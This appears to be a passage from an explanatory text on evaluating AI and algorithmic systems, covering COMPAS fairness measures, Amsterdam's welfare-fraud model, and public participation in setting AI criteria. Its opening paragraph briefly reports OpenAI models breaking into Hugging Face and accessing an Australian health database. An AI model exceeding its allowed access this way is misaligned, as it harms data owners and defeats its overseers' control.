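From outside, the decision looks like the result of a threshold rule, but a weighted sum with a heavy weight on staying within scope, or executives' fear of bad publicity, could also have produced it. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time. Since July its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database, and it had just paused some of its training. The contrast with April 2025 therefore doesn't prove that the new blocking rules changed the outcome.

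The public also rarely hears about the models a company nearly released or nearly stopped. One shelved model isn't enough to estimate how often the tests block a launch or let a bad model through. And because nobody used GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can compare the harm OpenAI avoided with the useful work its customers lost.

If OpenAI published the two evaluations and the scores of both GPT-6.1 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders could check whether the newer model had fixed the faults that stopped the older one.

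## Case reports: risk scores judged by rival measures of fairness

Florida's public records law gave outsiders access to scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared two years of scores with later arrests and accused the program of bias against black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, analysed the same data and rejected the accusation. Both judged the program on fairness alone, but they used different evaluation functions to measure it.

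### One set of counts, two verdicts

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are its counts for black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
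| Lower risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False-alarm rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk score. For black defendants it is 805 out of 1,795. The *miss rate* is the share of people with a new arrest who had a lower-risk score. ProPublica based its charge on these two rates.

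Northpointe relied on the *predictive value*, the share of defendants rated higher-risk who are later arrested again. This share is nearly the same for both groups, and in its *Response to ProPublica* the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also concluded, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had failed to show bias.

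Both measures address sensible questions. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to ask how likely the program is to label him higher risk anyway. A judge who sees a higher-risk label needs to know how much risk it indicates and whether that varies with the defendant's race.

Errors in the data do not explain the disagreement. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a processing mistake had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false-alarm and miss rates. Criminal records do not explain the whole gap between black and white defendants either. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, and still found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of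 a higher-risk label were 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

### Why both could be right

Chouldechova shows that the measures are tied together by arithmetic. If $p$ is a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who reoffend, then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{predictive value}}{\text{predictive value}} \times (1-\text{miss rate})$$

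Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 40% of reoffenders. But 50% of the people in one group reoffend, compared with 30% in the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Others flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
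| False-alarm rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool flags more people in the group with the higher reoffending rate, so it wrongly flags more people there. That group also has fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal predictive values, the false-alarm rates and the miss rates could not both have been equal across the two groups.

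*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. The first condition is *calibration*, which means that in each group, about 30% of people with a score of 30% reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too.

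Their proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of non-reoffenders and $y$ the average score of reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $p$, so

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

The other two conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. A base rate of 50% gives $x + y = 1$, and a base rate of 30% gives $0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3$. The only solution to both equations is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so the tool must predict every case perfectly.

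There are therefore only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, so a tool can meet all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, though that would not help a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also covers human judges who estimate risk. It applies before anyone combines the measures, whereas Arrow's theorem limits the rules for combining rankings.

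### The price of each kind of equality

If base rates differ, a developer has to choose which equality to give up. The developer could keep the predictive values equal and reduce false alarms for black defendants by flagging fewer of them. Chouldechova calculates that to match the false-alarm rate for white defendants in this way, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%.

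Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, which a developer could do by setting a higher cut-off for one group. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that when Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups, the predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. ProPublica presents the rise as a gain in accuracy, but it also means the same label indicates more risk for a black defendant than for a white one. If the new cut-off matched both error rates, it would also have raised the miss rate for black defendants from 28% to about 48%.

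### Whether the measures track fairness

Some critics think the conflict is less deep than it looks, because a measure can be a poor guide to fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they exclude everyone with a long stride. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Among people short enough to go safely, the rule excludes 20 of the 100 women and 40 of the 80 men. These false-alarm rates, 20% and 50%, differ only because men are taller on average. To equalise them, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

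Long also imagines a county that gives money to high-risk defendants instead of detaining them. Equalising the false-alarm rates would then require a higher cut-off for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

These examples are good evidence that unequal false-alarm rates do not by themselves prove unfairness, but the gap can still do harm. If a higher-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, the labels in the Broward data would lengthen the sentences of black defendants who did not reoffend by an average of 2.6 months more than those of white defendants who did not reoffend. Long argues only that the false-alarm gap is the wrong way to diagnose unfairness, not that using COMPAS is fair.

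Northpointe's argument has similar weaknesses. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a calibrated score can still discriminate. For example, a bank could base its scores on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood defaulted at the same rate, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would turn down creditworthy black applicants who lived in high-risk areas.

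Equal predictive value can also mislead. Suppose a court flags everyone with a risk above 50%. The flagged people in one group all have a risk of 60%, and those in the other all have a risk of 90%. The predictive values are then 60% and 90%, even though the court applied the same standard to everyone. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates between groups can mislead in practice for the same reason.

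Corbett-Davies and Goel usually prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat equally risky people alike. This may require taking sex into account. In Broward County, 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same score overstated women's risk relative to men's. The program therefore treated women unfairly by Northpointe's own standard. The company offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

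The preferred rule also leaves open where to set the threshold. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss costs between 2.6 and 15 times as much as a false alarm. To minimise total cost, a court would flag anyone with a risk above 28% on the first estimate and above 6% on the second. The dispute over fairness would then be about how to weigh public safety against the liberty of people who would not have reoffended.

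All these measures also depend on arrest records, which omit the many offenders police never identify. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offence. If police arrest black people more often, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often black defendants reoffend.

### Amsterdam chooses a measure

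Amsterdam tried to settle the question of fairness before launching Smart Check, a program for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, whereas Broward County was already using COMPAS when the public argument about fairness began. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, June 2025), a joint article by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city trained the program on 3,400 past investigations. The program used 15 characteristics of each applicant, but not gender, nationality or age. Flagged applicants were not automatically rejected, but investigators could demand their bank statements or visit their homes.

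Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged applicants, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
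| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rate, and the false discovery rate is 100% minus Northpointe's predictive value. As with COMPAS, the two measures give opposite results.

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

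That choice is defensible, but wrongly flagging the same share of each group does not give blameless applicants in both groups the same chance of avoiding a flag. The figures in the table imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would flag about 37% of the blameless non-Dutch applicants and 28% of the blameless Dutch ones.

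### Reweighting and the live pilot

In the city's 2022 test, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists *reweighted* the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among cases that had not merited it, they did the reverse. This made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model also became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, which the city had not tested for.

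Lighthouse Reports says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. This claim goes further than the theorems, which show only that the measures can't all be equal across groups when base rates differ. A poor model may have large gaps on several measures, and a more accurate one could narrow all of them.

From June to August 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

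Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold might have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 120 of the men (15%), a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 146 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

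### Objections that no measure recorded

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to leave out age. But Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the project from the start, and in March 2022, before the first bias test, the council called for an end to it. The council argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

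The council's objection was about whether the city should be using such a model at all, which none of the four measures tests. They compare how often a model flags or wrongly flags people in different groups, so a model that wrongly flagged half of every group would still be perfectly equal on the measure the city had chosen.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate, though he and others had wanted about a year more to improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described stopping as "a bit like no decision". The city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had already found to be biased against women and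 Dutch nationals.

### Exposing a choice or putting it off

Northpointe told ProPublica that it had designed COMPAS to be equally accurate for all groups. The public learned what this choice meant for false alarms, the second measure, only when outsiders counted them in Florida. The finding changed little in practice. Broward County said it had not changed how it used the scores. According to The Washington Post (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court mentioned the controversy in a ruling that still allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing.

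Amsterdam's measures had more effect. The city had to state which kind of error it most wanted to distribute equally, and it had a reason to stop when the pilot went wrong. But a good result after reweighting seemed to justify continuing, which helped the city put off the council's question for about 20 months. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

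The conflict over COMPAS is likely to recur wherever imperfect tools score groups with different base rates, because it follows from arithmetic. The reversal in Amsterdam does not follow from a theorem, so it shows that a correction can fail in use but not how often this happens. Amsterdam was also unusually careful. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Even in Amsterdam, the journalists had to rely on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results. A second pilot with more applicants could have shown whether reweighting had overcorrected the model or whether the first pilot's 1,600 applications were unusual.

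## Public input and the right to challenge criteria

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could comment on the city's criteria, but officials decided which ones to use. Companies usually choose the criteria and weights for chat assistants and feeds, and public bodies usually choose them for welfare and court systems or accept a supplier's. Several research teams have tested ways to let other people help choose. People can also contest criteria already in use, though they have only limited legal support.

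### Models that vote on food deliveries

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, finds recipients for surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers deliver it. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Spreading the food more fairly could mean longer drives. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved decide how an algorithm should make this trade-off.

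The 23 participants came from the staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and other factors, and a program fitted weights for these factors to the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and then keep whichever version represented them better.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The *Borda rule* combines the rankings by giving a recipient one point for each recipient ranked below it and adding up the points across rankings. If one model ranks three food pantries a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then b gets 3 points, a gets 2 and c gets 1. The dispatcher sees these points and each group's average ranking, and so can see when volunteers and recipients disagree.

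On past donations, the algorithm's recommendations would have distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers did, without making deliveries less efficient. This comparison did not measure the algorithm's effect on real deliveries.

Fifteen participants completed every individual session, including five from recipient organisations and two from donors. Because the groups were unequal in size, somebody also has to decide how much each group's votes count. The clients who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them.

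*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote among AI models that different people have contributed to a larger system. But contributing a model does not automatically give someone a say in how the system is used. The researchers assembled and ran their systems themselves, and they say this was not collective governance.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

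Constitutional AI is a method of training a language model on written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected such principles from 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had heard something about generative AI. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution cannot fulfil, 275 statements remained.

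*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. The selection rule was stricter than a simple majority, though. A program sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions, and each statement's score was the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the public constitution. If 86% of each group agreed with it, it scored 0.74 and was included. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed, it scored 0.38 and was excluded, even though about three quarters of all voters supported it. A minority too small or scattered to form its own opinion group can't block a statement this way. The researchers chose the cut-off for convenience, to give the public constitution as many ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95.

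Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but judged the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless.

The public's model scored 2 to 3 points lower than the other model at matching the opinions of each American political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The lower match is consistent with the participants' request for impartiality, since people who want an impartial assistant don't want it to share their politics.

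The model was an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic took a principle on accessibility for people with disabilities from the exercise and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

The participants chose the criteria but did not weight them. Each principle went into the constitution independently, and the model had to resolve any conflicts between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these trade-offs need much more human input.

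### Comparing public opinion with a finished document

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained the rankings and wrote criteria of their own, but did not review the Spec itself.

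A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement figure is difficult to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would score 50%. OpenAI also says that its ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec's wording.

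OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It was less willing to change rules with higher authority. It did not check the final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what they wanted.

Participants also judged each case on its own. Someone might approve of an assistant writing one persuasive political message for one user, yet oppose a rule that would let a campaign order a million of them. OpenAI gives large-scale political persuasion as an example of what its questions could not capture.

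### What single comparisons miss

Flanigan and Si (2026) show in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that this problem can arise even when a system has to satisfy only one person. Many people hold several values at once, and some of those values concern the whole pattern of decisions.

In a version of their example, a volunteer must say how a program should allocate two food parcels between Ben and her sister Ana. She gives equality 90% of the weight and family loyalty 10%.

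| Rule | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets both | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ben gets both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher asks her who should get the first parcel. To keep things equal, it should go to whoever won't get the second. She does not know who that will be, so she chooses Ana out of loyalty. She chooses Ana for the second parcel for the same reason, and a program that learns from her answers gives Ana both.

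Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such questions can reveal a priority that cancels out in this way. The proof assumes that the person treats all possible decisions in other cases alike. A volunteer who instead suspected that Ana usually got the parcels might well say Ben. The researcher could also tell her who had received the other parcel, which would bring out her concern for equality. Questions therefore need to describe the wider pattern of decisions.

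Raters have the same difficulty judging whether a chat assistant is even-handed. A rater who compares two replies to a question about one political party cannot tell whether the assistant would treat a question about another party the same way.

### Raters who cannot decide

Forcing people to choose also hides their hesitation. Flanigan and Si reanalysed 20 interviews in which people compared possible recipients of a donated kidney. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the interviews.

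Their model adds up the evidence for each option separately. Evidence of 0.50 for one patient and 0.45 for another means the person choosing is torn, while evidence of 0.03 and 0.02 means the person hardly cares. A standard model keeps only the differences, 0.05 and 0.01, so it treats both cases as near-ties.

To estimate how much is lost by forcing an answer, they simulated people with known weights on five features of the recipients. The simulated people answered normally when they had a clear view and used one of three shortcuts when they did not. The table shows the resulting loss as a share of the value at stake.

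| Shortcut when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important feature that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the recipient most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

Most decisions were barely worse, but a few could go badly wrong. The learned weights were also noticeably inaccurate, which matters if a developer publishes them as a record of what people value.

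Allowing the answer "I can't decide" greatly reduced the average loss. With moderate indecision, the loss after 25 questions was 0.03%, compared with 1.2% for forced answers, even when the forced answers contained only the kind of error the program expected. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing. These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, but real people might use the option to avoid thinking. Their answers would still help a system like Chang's Parity Model, which refers hard choices to people, by showing which choices people find hard.

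### Averages and juries

Combining answers from many people can hide disagreement even if each person answers clearly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size.

| | People who choose option A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

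The model gets the overall figure exactly right and both groups backwards. A developer who tested only the average would see no error.

To detect such errors, researchers need to know who gave each rating. The PRISM survey, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links ratings of 21 language models to the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries. Researchers can use it to study disagreement, but it does not by itself determine how any model should behave.

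*Jury learning*, a method that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, trains a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer specifies who should sit on a jury, and the system combines the predicted verdicts of raters who fit that description.

Suppose 20 of 100 raters belong to a group that a message insults. In that group, 80% call the message harmful, as do 30% of the other raters. Overall, 40% call it harmful, so a majority vote allows it. On a jury of 12 with half the seats reserved for the insulted group, an average of 6.6 jurors would call it harmful, and the message would probably be blocked. In the trial by Gordon and colleagues, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

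An ordinary majority vote also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to sign up as a rater. Jury learning requires the developer to choose the jury openly, so critics can object to the choice, but it doesn't determine which jury is right. Its predictions may also be poor for small groups. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing people more finely leaves fewer respondents in each group and encourages unsupported assumptions about its members.

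### Ways to contest a criterion

People who had no part in choosing the criteria may still be able to challenge them. The table lists the main ways to do so and how EU law treats each one.

| Means of challenge | What it lets a critic do | Position in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and weights | See what counts and how much | Platforms must disclose the main criteria behind recommendations, but publishing exact weights is mostly voluntary |
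| Reasons for a decision | Find out what decided a case | Required for some important decisions |
| Appeal to a person | Get one result reconsidered | Required for some fully automated decisions |
| Outside evaluators with their own tests | Look for faults that the developer did not test for | Mostly voluntary |
| Scheduled revision | Get the criterion itself changed | Mostly voluntary |

The right of appeal comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016. It restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. If an organisation makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's explicit consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain important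 decisions.

Both rights concern decisions about individuals. A rejected loan applicant can contest the refusal but gains no say over how heavily the lender weights income. They also offer little to someone whose chat assistant flatters them, because a flattering answer is rarely a decision with legal or similarly serious effects.

Users of chat assistants therefore depend largely on voluntary measures. OpenAI presents its published Model Spec as a reference that people can criticise, with a process for changing individual rules. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major update based partly on outside feedback.

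Publication is less useful if readers cannot see how the whole arrangement works. In workshops for *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants mapped the organisations around Avola, an algorithmic system listed in a public algorithm register. They added missing organisations and marked parts of the map that the register did not explain. Staff from civil society organisations asked about complaints channels.

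*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) presents a way to divide a budget among projects and explain the result in specific terms. Citizens help set the parameters of the rule before it runs. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the rule spent their share of a virtual budget. The method also produces a receipt for the share assigned to each value the citizens chose. A similar receipt for a welfare decision could list the criteria that counted for and against the applicant.

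Outside evaluators can judge a system by criteria its developer didn't use, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, but they need access to the system or its records. Without that access, critics can dispute the developer's criteria but can't test the system against others.

### Limits that no vote can change

Public participation does not guarantee good criteria. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not align AI with aggregated preferences. They propose a fixed minimum standard that requires a system to be as competent as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Communities could still adapt the system's language and manners, and make their own trade-offs between legitimate values.

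Kazeev and Phan's main evidence is that people say they want honest and accurate assistants, yet give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. They also point to places where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done. Training an assistant on local preferences there would push it toward helping arrange bribes.

The floor is a set of constraints, so no amount of approval can make up for breaking one. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a treatment's benefits to persuade a patient to take it, even if the lie would improve the patient's health. If no useful answer satisfies every constraint, the assistant refuses.

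Someone still has to interpret these constraints. Kazeev and Phan concede that absolute honesty is unrealistic and settle for a higher standard of honesty than the surrounding society's. They also accept that some laws are unjust and that some governments require AI models to endorse particular claims. They say a developer facing such a requirement must obey or leave the market. Because the constraints depend on such judgments, outsiders need a way to challenge them.

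The problem with ratings may lie in quick reactions to single answers more than in public judgment. When Huang and colleagues asked Americans for general principles, the participants favoured objectivity and reliable information, much as Kazeev and Phan would. A developer could consult the public on the floor, then prevent everyday ratings from overriding it. Changing the floor could require broad agreement across opinion groups, which would make it hard for a temporary majority to lower it.

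### Whether public input reaches the system

A more cynical objection is that consultation changes nothing. Amsterdam, for example, continued its welfare project long after the Participation Council asked it to stop. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, held workshops on technology and food in Detroit. They observe that rules for new technologies are often top-down and leave marginalised communities with little power until after harm has occurred.

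The best reply is to settle in advance what the consultation can change. An organisation can say which decisions are open, promise to publish the proposals it rejects and explain why, and give participants the power to stop the project if they object to it altogether. Without that power, participants may spend their time improving the criteria for a system they think should not exist.

Even a sincere promise to adopt the public's criteria covers only the written rules. Surveys and panels record what people want, but training may not produce it. Huang and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that a different constitution can produce a different model, because nothing else in the training varied. But they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models trained this way follow specific principles.

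OpenAI's 80% figure has a similar limit. It compares people's rankings with one model's interpretation of the Spec, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT follows the Spec in conversation.

Asking a model about its principles is also a weak test of whether it follows them. When Huang and colleagues prompted the public's model with a principle against giving information without high confidence in it, it produced a response agreeing that accuracy should be a high priority. The model could still include a made-up reference in its next answer. Participants would learn more if they wrote test cases before training and then judged the trained model's answers themselves, especially in cases where two of their principles conflict.
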